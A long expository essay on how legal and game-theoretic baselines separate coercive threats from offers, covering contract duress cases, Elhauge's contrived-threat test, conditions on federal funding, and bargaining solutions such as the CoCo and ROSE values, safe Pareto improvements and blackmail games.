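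The second part of Section 176 applies only when the resulting exchange is unfair. A threat is then improper if carrying it out would hurt the recipient without much benefit to the person making it, if his earlier unfair dealing made the threat much more effective, or if he is otherwise using power for illegitimate ends. *The Cenk K* fits the second condition well. The scheming drummer, who drums only to make people pay, fits the first. Here the rule takes account of why someone would carry out a threat, which a list of legal rights can't do. But a court must first decide what a fair exchange would have been.

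Australian courts are divided on duress by lawful threats. The New South Wales Court of Appeal rejected it in 2005, appeal courts in Victoria and Western Australia have accepted it, and the High Court has left the question open. According to Garske, most Australian authority favours a test proposed by James Edelman and Elise Bant, under which a threat is illegitimate if it is out of proportion to the legitimate interest behind the demand. Garske prefers Lord Hodge's standard because the other tests leave out how the person making the threat behaved beforehand. He answers the complaint that this standard is vague by comparing it to cricket, which survives even though umpires may penalise anything they consider unfair play.

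### Decisions since Times Travel

The English courts have kept the category of duress by a lawful act narrow. In *Al-Subaihi v Al-Sanea*, decided soon after the Supreme Court's ruling, the claimants had applied some pressure, but the judge held that it wasn't illegitimate. The law firm Trowers & Hamlins describes the threshold for this kind of duress as very high.

A much larger dispute concerned $3 billion that Russia lent to Ukraine in 2013 by buying its bonds. Ukraine stopped paying in 2015 and argued that Russia had forced it to borrow. It said that Russia had restricted trade and threatened its territory to keep it from signing an agreement with the European Union. According to the UK Supreme Court's summary of its ruling, *The Law Debenture Trust Corporation plc v Ukraine* (2023), the majority held that trade restrictions couldn't amount to duress on their own because they are a normal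 part of statecraft, but that threats of military force could because they involve violence against people and damage to property. The court sent that part of the defence to trial.

The two kinds of threat also differ in what the parties have to prove. If Ukraine proves that Russia threatened force, the bondholders' trustee must show that the threats played no part in Ukraine's decision to borrow. Ukraine doesn't have to show that they were decisive.

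Ukraine also argued that the trade restrictions broke international law. The majority thought this irrelevant, because English law governed the bonds and determined which pressure was illegitimate. Lord Carnwath disagreed. He thought the rules that govern relations between states should help determine what one state may do to another, and that the court shouldn't separate economic and military threats that belonged to a single campaign. If he was right, Ukraine could say that Russia's trade measures left it with less than it was owed, whereas under an English legal baseline it had no claim to that trade.

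Garske reads the 2021 and 2023 rulings together as recognising three kinds of duress by lawful acts: blackmail, improper manoeuvring and lawful threats to the person. The third kind matters when a government threatens force that may be lawful under its own rules.

In February 2026 a London court heard a claim by RMH, a German company that had borrowed about €2.5 million to run a steelworks and owed nearly €2.7 million by the trial. RMH said the lender had forced it into the loan by wrongly declaring an earlier borrower in default and by being slow to release its security over the steelworks' assets, which scared off other lenders. RMH's director told the court that the company had to accept the loan or collapse.

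RMH had missed the deadline for witness statements and had no evidence of its own. Bird found that the default was real, that the earlier borrower had mostly caused the delay and that other finance was probably available. The director had also suggested that the lender should have asked whether RMH felt under pressure and told RMH about other products. Bird rejected the assumption that the lender had any duty to look after RMH's interests.

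## Whether the threatened act would happen if threats were impossible

A baseline set by legal rights works badly for threats of lawful acts, such as the airline's threat to Times Travel. Elhauge (2016), in *Contrived Threats versus Uncontrived Warnings*, proposes instead to set the baseline by predicting what the person would have done if he had been unable to make any threat. A threat to do something lawful is contrived if he would not have done it, and is a warning if he would have done it anyway. Elhauge thinks only contrived threats coerce.

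Elhauge leaves some cases to other rules. Courts don't need his test if the threatened act is illegal, if the resulting agreement would be illegal even between willing parties, or if the person making the threat has a legal power to compel the other without any agreement. He also requires that carrying out the threat would leave the victim significantly worse off, which keeps trivial disputes out of court.

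### The salmon fishermen

His main example is *Alaska Packers' Association v Domenico*, an American case from 1902. Fishermen in San Francisco agreed to work a season in Alaska for $50 each plus two cents for every salmon. Once there, they said they would stop work and go home unless the company raised the $50 to $100. The company had put $150,000 into a cannery and couldn't find replacements in time for the short season, so it agreed. The fishermen blamed defective nets, but the trial court rejected this explanation. The appeal court held that the promise of extra pay wasn't binding.

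If the fishermen could not have made the threat, they would almost certainly have kept fishing. Walking out would have meant losing the season's wages, paying their own way home and risking a lawsuit. Elhauge then supposes that another firm in Alaska had offered them $90. In that case they would have left for the better pay, so telling the company would have been a warning.

Suppose each man's work is worth $300 to the company and the journey home costs him $20. The table leaves out the payment per salmon.

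| Outcome | Company | Fisherman with no other job | Fisherman with a $90 job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works for $50 | 250 | 50 | 50 |
| Works for $100 | 200 | 100 | 100 |
| Walks out | 0 | −20 | 90 |

For the company, a = 200 and b = 0 whether or not the rival firm exists. Without the rival, n = 250, so the demand is a threat. With the rival, n = 0, so the demand is an offer.

Suppose courts refuse to enforce deals like this, so that nobody gains by proposing them. If the rival firm exists, the fishermen leave. The company gets 0 instead of 200 and each man gets 90 instead of 100, so the courts' refusal hurts both sides. If there is no rival, the men work for $50 and the company gets 250 instead of 200.

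Refusing to enforce contrived threats costs each fisherman $50 this season. But Elhauge argues that even people who might make such threats do better if nobody can profit from them. He considers what a contrived threat can lead to:

- The company accepts a change that costs it more than the fishermen gain. Companies that expect this will pay less from the start or invest less in canneries, and they may make similar threats themselves.
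- The company accepts a change that costs it less than the fishermen gain. The fishermen didn't need a threat for this, because they could have paid the company to agree and still come out ahead.
- The company refuses. If the fishermen carry out the threat, the company gets 0 and each man gets −20. If they back down, everyone has wasted time on a quarrel.

A pay rise costs the company what the fishermen gain, but companies that expect one will offer lower wages in San Francisco. The argument is weaker between strangers. The scheming drummer has no contract with his neighbour, so nobody pays him less in anticipation of his threat, and he loses if his scheme stops working. The case against him has to rest on the neighbour's loss and the pointless drumming.

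A threat can also be partly contrived. In an example from the *Restatement (Second) of Contracts*, the price of metal rises, and a supplier who has promised castings at 50 cents demands 75. Rivals sell the same castings for 55 cents, but with a delay of several months. The supplier might have refused to supply the castings at 50 cents, but presumably not at 55, so Elhauge counts the demand for 75 as contrived. He thinks this is why courts look at whether the new terms are fair.

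### Bluffs, commitments and warnings

A contrived threat need not be a bluff. A supplier may withhold deliveries one day at a time because each day hurts the customer more than it hurts him, and he expects her to give in soon. Someone else may carry out a threat to save face, or to make his next threat more convincing. Both would act once they had made the threat, though neither would have acted if threats had been impossible.

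The legal scholars Oren Bar-Gill and Omri Ben-Shahar would have courts enforce deals made under credible threats, meaning threats that the person would carry out. Elhauge objects that this can be circular. Suppose a man carries out threats only to build a reputation that will win him better deals later. His threats are credible only if courts enforce those later deals, so courts can't decide whether to enforce them by asking whether his threats are credible.

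Schelling also distinguished threats from warnings. On Elhauge's reading, he counts a statement as a warning if, just before making it, the speaker would have found it in his interest to do what he describes. But people can change what is in their interest. Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, imagines a man who wants to pay $16,000 for a house worth $20,000 to him. The man makes an enforceable bet with a third party, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Paying even $17,000 would now cost him $22,000 in total, so he would walk away. A seller who knows this has to take his price or lose the sale.

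The builder who demands 12,000 for a job he agreed to do for 10,000 could use the same trick. Suppose he would make a profit of 1,000 at the agreed price, but first bets 5,000 that he won't finish for less than 12,000. Finishing at 10,000 would now lose him 4,000. If walking out would cost him less than that in damages, his statement that he will walk out is a warning on Schelling's definition. Elhauge calls it a contrived threat, because the builder would never have made the bet if he couldn't use it to put pressure on the owner. (Schelling was explaining which threats work, and drew no conclusion about which are wrong.)

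Elhauge's test also handles the landlord who turns the heating off in November so that he can charge for it in December. If he could never have demanded money for heat, he would have had no reason to turn it off, unless saving fuel was reason enough. His December demand is therefore contrived, even if his tenant has got used to the cold. We don't have to pick a date for the forecast, because we assume that he couldn't make threats at any point.

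### Blackmail and the only buyer

An acquaintance who asks a husband for $10,000 to hide an affair would gain little by telling the wife, and he might face a slander suit. If he couldn't ask for money, he would probably keep quiet, so his threat is contrived. A journalist who asks for money but would otherwise publish the story is giving a warning, and both she and the husband prefer payment to publication. Elhauge thinks the reason to ban her deal is the harm to people who would have learned something important. That reason is strong when the secret is a crime, but he admits it is weaker when the secret is merely embarrassing. He suggests that some laws ban deals over embarrassing secrets too, partly because courts would make mistakes in telling warnings from contrived threats.

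Berman's old lawnmower is a problem for this account, because its owner, who would otherwise have given it away, seems to be making a contrived threat too. Elhauge has an answer for sales with no market price. Suppose the collector would pay up to $500. The owner is making a contrived threat by insisting on more than nothing, but the collector is also making one by refusing to pay the full $500. The test can't favour either of them, so the sale stands. (Where there is a usual price, the test gives a clear result. A doctor who demands $1 billion to save Bill Gates's life is making a contrived threat, because she would otherwise treat him at her normal rate.)

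This seems right about the mower, but the acquaintance's silence also has only one buyer and no market price. The obvious difference is that the husband already has his secret, while the collector doesn't yet have the mower, but what each starts with is another baseline.

### Penalties and refusals to subsidise

American constitutional lawyers have a similar problem with conditions on government benefits. A government may often refuse a benefit altogether, but it may not order people to give up a constitutional right. Lawyers disagree about when it may give the benefit only to people who give up the right. Judges usually reject such a condition if losing the benefit is a penalty for using the right, and allow it if the government is merely declining to subsidise something. A baseline of legal entitlement doesn't help, because people have no legal claim to most benefits, so nearly every condition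 would count as an offer.

Kreimer's *Allocational Sanctions* (1984) used three baselines, which Elhauge summarises as history, equality and prediction. We compare losing the benefit with what the person received before (history), what the government gives other people (equality), and what the government would have done if it couldn't have imposed the condition (prediction).

These can be applied to *National Federation of Independent Business v. Sebelius*, a 2012 Supreme Court case. The Affordable Care Act of 2010 expanded Medicaid, a health insurance programme for poorer Americans that the federal government and the states fund together. Chief Justice John Roberts explains, in the excerpts in KFF Health News' *Roberts Says Law's Offer To States On Medicaid 'Is A Gun To The Head'*, that the expansion gave states money if they covered everyone below a certain income. A state that refused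 could lose its existing Medicaid money as well as the new money. The existing money made up over 10% of most states' budgets, according to Teaching American History's *National Federation of Independent Business v. Sebelius* (2012), and Roberts called the threat to remove it "economic dragooning". The Court ruled that Congress could withhold only the new money from states that refused.

| Baseline | Withholding the old money | Withholding the new money |
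|---|---|---|
| History | penalty | no penalty |
| Equality with states that accept | penalty | penalty |
| Prediction | penalty | no penalty |

The ruling is consistent with a baseline set by past practice and with one set by predicting what would happen without the threat. Elhauge argues for the predictive baseline. Congress preferred an expanded Medicaid to the existing program, but it preferred the existing program to none, so it would have kept paying the existing funds if it couldn't have made the threat. It would have paid the new funds only in return for the expansion.

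The historical baseline and the predicted baseline give different results when a government is about to abolish a benefit anyway. Kreimer defends the historical baseline, arguing that people come to rely on what they have been getting. Elhauge replies that if Congress would otherwise have abolished Medicaid, forbidding the condition would have led Congress to abolish it, which is worse for the people who rely on it.

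Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg, who didn't think the states had been coerced, pointed out that Congress could have repealed Medicaid and then offered a larger version. This is like the landlord's scheme, and Elhauge answers that the repeal would be contrived if Congress would have repealed Medicaid only to get states to accept the expansion. The government had also argued that the expansion was generous enough to leave states better off. Elhauge says that if the states had thought so too, Congress wouldn't have needed the threat. A year after the ruling, fourteen states had turned the expansion down.

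It is less clear that the judges were using his test. Four of the seven who found coercion focused on the states' lack of a reasonable alternative. In *The Missing Constitutional Law of Executive Conditions*, Huberfeld and Lawrence (2026) think the Court left open whether the problem was the amount of money, the share a state could lose, or the link between a new condition and an older programme.

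In 2013 the Court held that Congress could refuse to fund campaigns to legalise prostitution, but couldn't deny federal money for fighting HIV to groups that wouldn't adopt a policy opposing prostitution. The ruling fits Elhauge's test, since Congress wanted the HIV work done anyway. Judges used to cite the ruling about a dozen times a year, but Huberfeld and Lawrence count 46 published decisions citing it in 2025. By then the second Trump administration had begun to attach its own conditions to federal money, such as requiring recipients to certify that they run no diversity programmes that break anti-discrimination law. Huberfeld and Lawrence find that courts disagree about whether rules developed for conditions set by Congress apply to the administration's conditions.

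Prediction is harder here because two branches of government are involved. Congress may want a grant paid with or without the condition, while an administration that dislikes the programme might cancel the grant if it couldn't impose the condition. On Elhauge's test, the administration would then be giving a warning. But if the law doesn't allow the administration to cancel the grant, a court can reject the threatened cancellation for that reason alone.

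### Proving what would have happened

Elhauge says his test doesn't require judges to examine anyone's purpose. But in practice, evidence about what people would have done is often evidence about their motives, and they can lie about both. A fisherman could say he was so angry that he would have gone home anyway. Elhauge replies that anger is easy to fake, and that people may work themselves into real anger to make a threat more convincing. He therefore thinks courts are right to ask for an objective reason or a concrete benefit, though this will sometimes block a genuine warning. He adds that contract courts already settle such questions, and that "a difficult factual question beats a vacuous standard". By contrast, Seidenfeld and Mungan make motive the test in *Duress as Rent-Seeking*, where a threat is wrongful when rent-seeking motivates it.

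Predictions about what a legislature would do are easy to adjust to fit a preferred conclusion. The Supreme Court once allowed Congress to deny food stamps to people who went on strike. Elhauge thinks this was correct if Congress would rather have withheld food stamps than used them to fund strikes, and he doesn't find that prediction obviously wrong. I find it hard to believe that Congress would have abolished food stamps for everyone to keep them from strikers.

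Plea bargaining is an even harder case. A prosecutor who adds charges after a defendant refuses to plead guilty is probably making a contrived threat, but usually nobody knows what charges she would have brought if bargaining were impossible. The legal scholar Albert Alschuler argues that sentences after trial are heavier than they would be in a system without plea bargains. Elhauge accepts that if Alschuler is right, his own reasoning would condemn plea bargaining in general. Deciding whether a defendant received a threat or a warning may then require predicting how a whole justice system would work without plea bargaining.

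### Contrived threats that seem acceptable

A government that threatens to fine speeding drivers would have much less reason to fine them if it couldn't use the threat to slow them down. The threat is therefore largely contrived, but few people object to it. Elhauge can reply that the government has the power to forbid speeding, so it may coerce drivers and his test doesn't apply.

Private people usually have no such power. In Lyons's example, a donor says she will stop giving to a college unless it admits more women. If she would have kept giving had she been unable to set terms, her threat is contrived. Her good cause doesn't change this result, because Elhauge thinks people with a right to choose for themselves should be free from even well-meant coercion. Unless the college can easily do without her money, his test implies that she coerces it. A donor who had already decided to stop giving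 could make the same demand without coercing anyone, so the test favors the less generous donor.

With Nozick's slave, the test errs in the other direction. The owner would beat the slave even if he could make no proposals. The test therefore classes his proposal to skip the beating as a warning where the law allows the beating. Elhauge replies to moral baselines in general that refusing to enforce such bargains only ensures that the immoral act goes ahead, and that the remedy is to penalise the act itself. This is a good reason not to stop the slave from taking the deal, but it doesn't show that he takes it freely.

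## Disagreement points in bargaining theory

In the cases so far, the baseline affected what we call a proposal. In bargaining theory, it also affects how much each side gets.

Suppose Ann and Ben can share 10 if they agree on how to divide it, and get nothing if they don't. The disagreement point is then 0 for each. When people can pay each other, bargaining theorists usually divide the gain over the disagreement point equally, so Ann and Ben get 5 each. Now suppose a firm will pay Ann 4 if the talks fail. An agreement then adds only 6 to what they would have anyway. Each gets half of that gain, so Ann gets 4 + 3 = 7 and Ben gets 3.

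If *p* is what Ann gets without an agreement and *q* is what Ben gets, her share is (10 + *p* − *q*)/2. She therefore gains as much from lowering *q* by 1 as from raising *p* by 1.

The equal split is a special case of a rule that the mathematician John Nash proposed in 1950, which picks the agreement that maximises the product of the two parties' gains. *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (Nash, 1950), a paper for the RAND Corporation, describes two ways to reach a solution. The first is to list the properties that any solution should have and show that only one outcome has them all. The second is to model the negotiation itself as a game.

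### Choosing the threats first

Nash's original 1950 rule took the disagreement point as given. In *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (1953), Nash let the parties choose it. Each party first picks a threat, meaning what they will do if the talks fail, and the two threats set the disagreement point. The parties then divide the gains by the 1950 rule. Nash assumed that something would force them to carry out their threats, since carrying one out often hurts the person who made it.

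Suppose Ann has no other job, but can press a button that would lower her payoff by 2 and Ben's by 6. If she threatens to press it, the disagreement point becomes (−2, −6). Agreement would now raise their combined payoff by 18, from −8 to 10, so each gets 9 more than at the disagreement point. Ann ends up with 7 and Ben with 3, and nobody presses the button.

Threatening to press the button gains Ann as much as having the job that pays 4. In general, a threat benefits the person making it if carrying it out would hurt the other person more, and the gain is half the difference. If the button would cost Ben 20, Ann would get 14 and Ben −4, so he would give her the whole 10 and another 4 of his own.

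The disagreement point can't tell us whether Ann is threatening Ben, because it is simply what he gets if he refuses. If we used it as the baseline, *b* would equal *n* in every negotiation, and every proposal would be an offer, including a robber's. We need another outcome for comparison, such as the default outcome in models of extortion. For Ben, *a* = 3 and *b* = −6, and there are at least three candidates for *n*:

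| Baseline for Ben | n | Result |
|---|---|---|
| No agreement, and Ann presses the button | −6 | offer |
| No agreement, and no button | 0 | throffer |
| The agreement they would reach without the button | 5 | threat |

### The CoCo value

Kalai and Kalai (2010), in *Engineering Cooperation in Two-Player Strategic Games*, reach the same split by a different method. They call their solution the cooperative-competitive value, or CoCo value. It applies to two-player games in which the players can make binding agreements and pay each other, and it has two parts:

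- In the cooperative part, the players choose the outcome with the largest total and share it equally.
- In the competitive part, each player tries to get as far ahead of the other as possible. Half of the resulting lead becomes a payment from the player who is behind.

The players only imagine playing the competitive part, to work out who should pay whom. In the button example, the cooperative part gives Ann and Ben 5 each. If Ann leaves the button alone, neither is ahead, but pressing it puts her 4 ahead. Ben therefore pays her 2, so Ann ends up with 7 and Ben with 3.

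The method works well for ordinary competition. Kalai and Kalai (2011), in *Cooperation in Two Person Games, Revisited*, describe two hot-dog sellers who can each go to a beach with 200 customers or an airport with 80. The first seller makes $3 per customer and the second makes $1. If they choose the same place, they share its customers. Each does better at the beach whatever the other does, so without an agreement both go there and make $300 and $100. Competing at the beach is also each seller's most effective threat. They would make $680 between them if the first took the beach and the second the airport. The CoCo value is $440 for the first and $240 for the second, so the first seller pays the second $160 to go to the airport.

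But the CoCo value doesn't distinguish between withholding a benefit and causing harm. In another of Kalai and Kalai's examples, one player can give up $1 to bring the other $101. Under the CoCo value, she does it in return for $51, so each gains $50. Now suppose she can instead give up $1 to *cost* the other player $101. The cooperative part is worth nothing, since the best they can do together is leave things alone, but she could get $100 ahead of him. He therefore pays her $50 to do nothing, which is as much as she gained by helping him in the first case.

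### Why the axioms reward threats

Kalai and Kalai prove that the CoCo value is the only solution with five properties:

- The players get the largest total available.
- A player who does better than the other in every possible outcome also gets the larger value.
- Adding a fixed amount to a player's payoffs adds the same amount to that player's value.
- Adding a strategy that only mixes existing ones at random changes nothing.
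- Giving a player another strategy never lowers that player's value.

In the forum post *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions??*, Diffractor blames the last property. The argument can be adapted to the button. If Ann can only press it, but Ben has a switch that gives Ann 7 and himself 3 instead, Ben will use the switch. Under the last property, giving Ann back her other options, including leaving the button alone, can't reduce her value, so she still gets at least 7. Removing the switch changes nothing, because the two could reach the same result by agreement. A similar argument guarantees Ben at least 3, so the split has to be 7 and 3.

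Diffractor thinks the mistake is giving Ann back her options. Ben might be willing to pay someone who had no choice but to hurt him, but that doesn't mean he should pay someone who could leave him alone. In the game of Chicken, where two drivers speed towards each other, a sensible driver swerves for a car built without a steering wheel, but has less reason to always give way to a driver who can steer.

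Kalai and Kalai defend the property by saying that an arbiter should reward players, or at least not punish them, for revealing more options, because this helps achieve the largest total. That is a good reason to reward a hot-dog seller for being able to work at the airport, but it doesn't apply to Ann's button, which can't increase the total.

The property also gives people a reason to invent new ways to hurt each other. If you find an action that costs you nothing and that another person would pay $1,000 to avoid, the CoCo value entitles you to $500 for not taking it.

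### Gauthier's proviso

The philosopher David Gauthier tried to exclude such gains by limiting what can count as the disagreement point. In *Morals by agreement* (1986), he argues that morality consists of terms that rational people would agree on. Those terms depend heavily on where people start, which he calls the initial bargaining position. Lehning explains in *Right Constraints?* that any unfairness in that position is likely to carry over into the agreement.

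Gauthier illustrates the problem with a society of masters and slaves. The masters pay for the means of coercion, and the slaves suffer under coercion. So one master proposes a bargain in which the masters stop using force and the slaves keep serving them voluntarily.

Suppose a slave's work is worth 10 to the master, who spends 4 on forcing him to do it. For the slave, the work is as bad as losing 8, and the beatings are as bad as losing another 6. The master ends up with 6 and the slave with −14. If they agreed that the slave would work without being forced, they would have 10 and −8. Both gain if slavery is the disagreement point, but the slave is still worse off than at 0, which is what each would have if they had nothing to do with each other. Once the master stops using force, the slave has no reason to keep working. *24. Morals by Agreement* (2009) quotes Gauthier as saying that if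 you seize what I produce and then propose a deal, I may have to accept it, but "I will not voluntarily comply".

He therefore adds a rule, which he calls the proviso, that nobody may improve their own starting position by worsening someone else's. He takes it from Nozick's reading of John Locke, who thought people could acquire land if they left "enough, and as good" for others. To see whether Ann worsens Ben's position, we compare it with what it would have been without her. She may still worsen his position if this is necessary to avoid worsening her own.

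Under the proviso, Ann can't count the harm from her button, so the disagreement point returns to (0, 0) and the split returns to 5 and 5. The proviso also distinguishes between the two drummers, since only the man who drums for pleasure would lose something by stopping. The hot-dog sellers can probably both stay at the beach, because the one who left would earn less.

Gauthier rejects two other starting points. The economist James Buchanan used the outcome people would reach without cooperating, and the game theorist John Harsanyi used the outcome of their threats. Buchanan's starting point handles the button case, because Ann loses 2 by pressing the button and so wouldn't press it for its own sake. But it doesn't help the slaves, because slavery is worth 6 to the master even without a bargain.

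The difficulty is persuading the master to accept the proviso. Gauthier's argument applies to people who want others to keep agreements voluntarily. A master who can go on using force may prefer the 6 he gets from slavery to whatever he could get by dealing with free people.

### The ROSE value

Diffractor looked for a solution that doesn't need a moral rule. One idea was to use a disagreement point that both parties would stick to if talks failed, because neither could do better by changing only their own behaviour. Ann wouldn't press the button under that disagreement point, so she and Ben would split the 10 equally.

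But there may be several such points, and people would then have to bargain over which one to use. In Chicken, for example, either driver could be the one who swerves. A commenter on the post also noted that people would have an incentive to change their preferences before bargaining. If Ann could learn to get enjoyment worth 3 from pressing the button, she would press it when talks failed. The disagreement point would become (1, −6), and she would get 8.5. Another suggestion in the comments was to use whatever actually happens when talks fail, but we rarely see this if people usually reach agreement.

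Diffractor next proposed the ROSE value, short for random-order surplus extraction. With two players, we imagine each in turn committing to a move first. The first player gives the second just enough to go along with the plan, instead of responding in whatever way suits the second player best. The second player can then suggest a better joint plan and keep any further gain. We average the payoffs from both orders.

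Suppose Ben is about to open a shop. In North Street it would be worth 8 to him and nothing to Ann, while in South Street it would be worth 5 to each of them. All Ann can do is pay him. If she goes first, she has to pay him 3 to choose South Street, which leaves her with 2 and him with 8. If Ben goes first, he commits to North Street, and she again has to pay him 3 to move. The average over the two orders is therefore 2 for Ann and 8 for Ben.

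Now suppose Ann can do 6 of damage to Ben's shop in either street, at no cost to herself. North Street is still worth 3 more to him than South Street, so she still has to pay him 3 to move. The damage only reduces the total. Diffractor proved a general version of this result. If every player gets buttons that destroy the others' payoffs, and can press them alongside any other move, the ROSE value doesn't change, however powerful the buttons are.

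The result doesn't cover damage that depends on what Ben does. If Ann can damage his shop only if it is in North Street, she can make South Street his better choice without paying him. Each gets 5 when she goes first. When Ben goes first, she still gets 2 and he gets 8, so on average Ann gets 3.5 and Ben gets 6.5.

| What Ann can do | CoCo value (Ann, Ben) | ROSE value (Ann, Ben) |
|---|---|---|
| No damage | 1, 9 | 2, 8 |
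| 6 of damage in either street | 4, 6 | 2, 8 |
| 60 of damage in either street | 31, −21 | 2, 8 |
| 6 of damage in North Street only | 4, 6 | 3.5, 6.5 |
| 60 of damage in North Street only | 5, 5 | 3.5, 6.5 |

This exception matters because ordinary threats, such as the robber's, are conditional. Diffractor acknowledges that conditional threats still benefit the threatener, but points out that her gain depends on what she gets from the other person's compliance, not on how much harm she could do. In the last two rows, Ann gains nothing extra from being able to do ten times as much damage.

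A reader raised a different objection. Suppose a baker has already made a loaf and can only give it to a customer or throw it away. Under the ROSE value, the customer needs to pay him just enough to make him prefer handing it over, say one cent, however much she wants the bread. The reader suggested that the baker could phone her before baking. If the ingredients cost $1, she would promise to pay $1.01. If there was only a 50% chance that she would want the loaf, she could promise to pay $2.02 if she did. The baker would then cover his costs but still make almost no profit.

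Berman's old lawnmower is a similar case. The baker can charge more than a cent for the finished loaf only if he is ready to throw it away, even though he would rather sell it cheaply, and the ROSE value gives him nothing for this. The CoCo value would give him half of what the loaf is worth to the buyer. However, Diffractor gets an even split of the gain in a game where both sides must name the same deal or get nothing, so a widget worth $5 to its owner and $13 to a buyer sells for $9. The baker's profit therefore seems to depend on whether he can insist on a price as a move in the game.

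### Threatening to pay someone

The threats so far involve harming someone or withholding something. Ramírez, Nagel and colleagues (2025), in *Non-coercive extortion in game theory*, show that a promise to give money away can have the same effect. In one of their examples, Ann chooses Top or Bottom while Ben chooses Left or Right. Ann's payoff comes first in each cell:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
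| Top | 4, 4 | 8, 6 |
| Bottom | 6, 8 | 10, 10 |

Ann does better with Bottom and Ben with Right, whatever the other does, so they get 10 each. An outsider now tells Ann that unless she pays him 2, he will give Ben 3 whenever Ben chooses Left. Left would then be worth 11 to Ben and Right only 10, so he would switch, and Ann would get 6. If she pays, she keeps 8 and the outsider owes Ben nothing. The outsider could charge her anything below 4, provided he promised Ben more than 2.

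In a stranger version, the outsider promises the money to the person he is extorting. Suppose we swap Ben's payoffs in the top row, so that he prefers Left when Ann chooses Top. The outsider tells Ann to pay him 2, or he will give her 3 whenever she chooses Top. With the extra 3, Top would be better for her whatever Ben did. Ben would expect this and choose Left, leaving her with 7. She would rather pay the outsider and keep 8.

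Ramírez and colleagues calculate that the first version works in 56.25% of two-player games with two choices each, and the second in about 16.7%. Games where both players get their best outcome are especially vulnerable, because either player has something to lose. The calculations assume that everyone is rational and knows the payoffs. The outsider also needs a binding commitment, because he would prefer not to pay once Ann has refused. Ramírez and colleagues suggest that he could use a smart contract, a program on a blockchain that makes the payment automatically.

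They call this extortion non-coercive because the outsider uses a reward instead of a punishment. But in the first version, Ann has *a* = 8, *b* = 6 and *n* = 10, so it is a threat under Steiner's inequalities. Gauthier's proviso excludes it too, because the outsider gains by leaving Ann worse off than she would be without him. A moral baseline probably makes it an offer, since Ann is not entitled to have Ben choose Right and people may normally give their money to whomever they like.

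### Gains over the agents' own default play

Gauthier and Diffractor both try to stop people from profiting by threats. A safe Pareto improvement is a more modest goal. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that studies conflict between AI systems, defines it as a change to how agents bargain that makes all of them better off, whatever strategies they started with. The baseline is how the agents would otherwise have played.

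Suppose that Ann demands 7 and says she will press the button if Ben refuses. Ben gives in four times out of five, and the rest of the time she presses it. On average, Ann gets 5.2 and Ben gets 1.2. They could agree to bargain exactly as before, except that if Ben refuses, Ann doesn't press the button and they both get nothing. Ann would then average 5.6 and Ben 2.4. Both would gain without having to agree on what is fair, but Ben would still get much less than the 5 he would get under the proviso.

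Another method is to give the negotiator a surrogate goal. Ben could hand the negotiation to an agent who also cares about something worthless to him, such as a particular pebble. If Ann finds it slightly easier to threaten the pebble than to threaten Ben, she will do that instead. The agent must give in to these threats as often as Ben would have given in to threats against himself, or Ann will go back to threatening Ben. When Ann carries out a threat against the pebble, Ben loses nothing he values.

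Both methods depend on people making the same demands as before. If refusals cost Ann less, she might demand 9 instead of 7. Ben would then average only 0.8 even if he still gave in four times out of five, less than the 1.2 he started with. So he has a reason to take part only if doing so doesn't lead her to demand more.

The demand she would otherwise have made could mean at least two things. It could be what she would demand if Ben refused to take part, or what she would have demanded if she had known in advance that he would refuse. These differ in an example from the Center on Long-Term Risk, where an agent demands 60% whether or not the other side takes part, but would have demanded only 50% if it had known from the start that the other side wouldn't. The Center's researchers haven't settled which condition is needed.

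Caspar Oesterheld, who helped develop the idea, has also pointed out a gap in the argument for it. Even if an arrangement is better than the agents' default strategies, that doesn't explain why they should choose it over some entirely different strategy. Ben does better with 2.4 than with 1.2, but he might do better still by never giving in to the button, if Ann could predict this before deciding whether to threaten him.

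## Defining extortion by a default outcome

We can't tell from a disagreement point whether Ann is extorting Ben, so models of extortion add a default outcome, which is what happens if she makes no threat. One way to avoid choosing a default is to look instead at how much worse off Ann would be if she carried out her threat than if she didn't.

### Ellsberg's game

Daniel Ellsberg's 1959 lecture *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail* (1968) treats blackmail and military deterrence as the same art of influencing people by threats. In his game, the victim can resist or comply, and the threatener can accept that choice or punish the victim.

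*The Blackmail Equation*, a post by the researcher Stuart Armstrong, gives payoffs for a game of the same form, based on a model by Eliezer Yudkowsky. A baron and a countess have had an affair, and the baron demands 10 for keeping it secret. Revealing it would cost each of them 100. The baron's payoff comes first:

| | Baron keeps quiet | Baron reveals the affair |
|---|---|---|
| Countess pays | 10, −10 | −90, −110 |
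| Countess refuses | 0, 0 | −100, −100 |

If the countess refuses, revealing the affair costs the baron 100 and keeping quiet costs him nothing. Unless he has bound himself in advance, he will keep quiet, so she can safely refuse. Ellsberg thought most threats were implausible for this reason. *Threats Without Binding Commitment* (Shavell and Spier, 2002) reaches the same result with a model in which nobody can make binding commitments. In that model, a threat that is costly to carry out can't extract any money.

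In practice, people do give in to such threats. In December 1958 an old lady put a glass of clear liquid on a bank counter, with a note saying that it was acid and that she would throw it at the teller. As the columnist Tim Harford points out in InvestSMART's *The art of blackmail* (2013), throwing it would only have lengthened her prison sentence. The teller gave her a bag of money anyway. When the police arrested her during a later robbery, her glass contained tap water.

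Ellsberg listed four ways to make a threat more believable:

- The threatener binds himself irrevocably.
- He puts up a forfeit that he will lose if he backs down.
- He makes the victim unsure what it would be rational for him to do.
- He appears to be irrational, or really is.

Schelling's house buyer puts up a forfeit by betting that he won't go above his price. Schelling also imagines a man who knocks on a door and says he will stab himself on the porch unless he gets $10, and who is more likely to get the money if his eyes are bloodshot.

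In *The Blackmail Equation*, the baron can bind himself to one of four rules: always reveal the affair, never reveal it, reveal it only if the countess pays, or reveal it only if she doesn't. She will pay only under the last rule, which earns him 10. Always revealing it would lose him 100, and the other two rules would earn him nothing. Once he has committed himself to the last rule, it doesn't matter how much he would lose by revealing the affair, because she pays and he never has to reveal it. The same would be true if he also promised to burn down his own palace, as long as she still believed him.

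### Using the cost as a test

Based on these models, one could define extortion without using a baseline, as a demand backed by a threat that the threatener would rather not carry out. *Factors of extortion scenarios* says that carrying out a threat usually makes the extorter worse off, or at least no better off.

But some extorters would gain by doing what they threaten. A commenter on Vladimir Nesov's *Unpacking the Concept of “Blackmail”* (2010) imagines a man who enjoys blowing up cars and demands $10,000 to spare yours. His demand is still extortion, but whether carrying out a threat would hurt the extorter matters more when deciding how to respond. If a newspaper will pay the baron well for his story, he will publish it even if he expects the countess to refuse. But he has no reason to threaten someone who won't pay if publishing would only hurt him.

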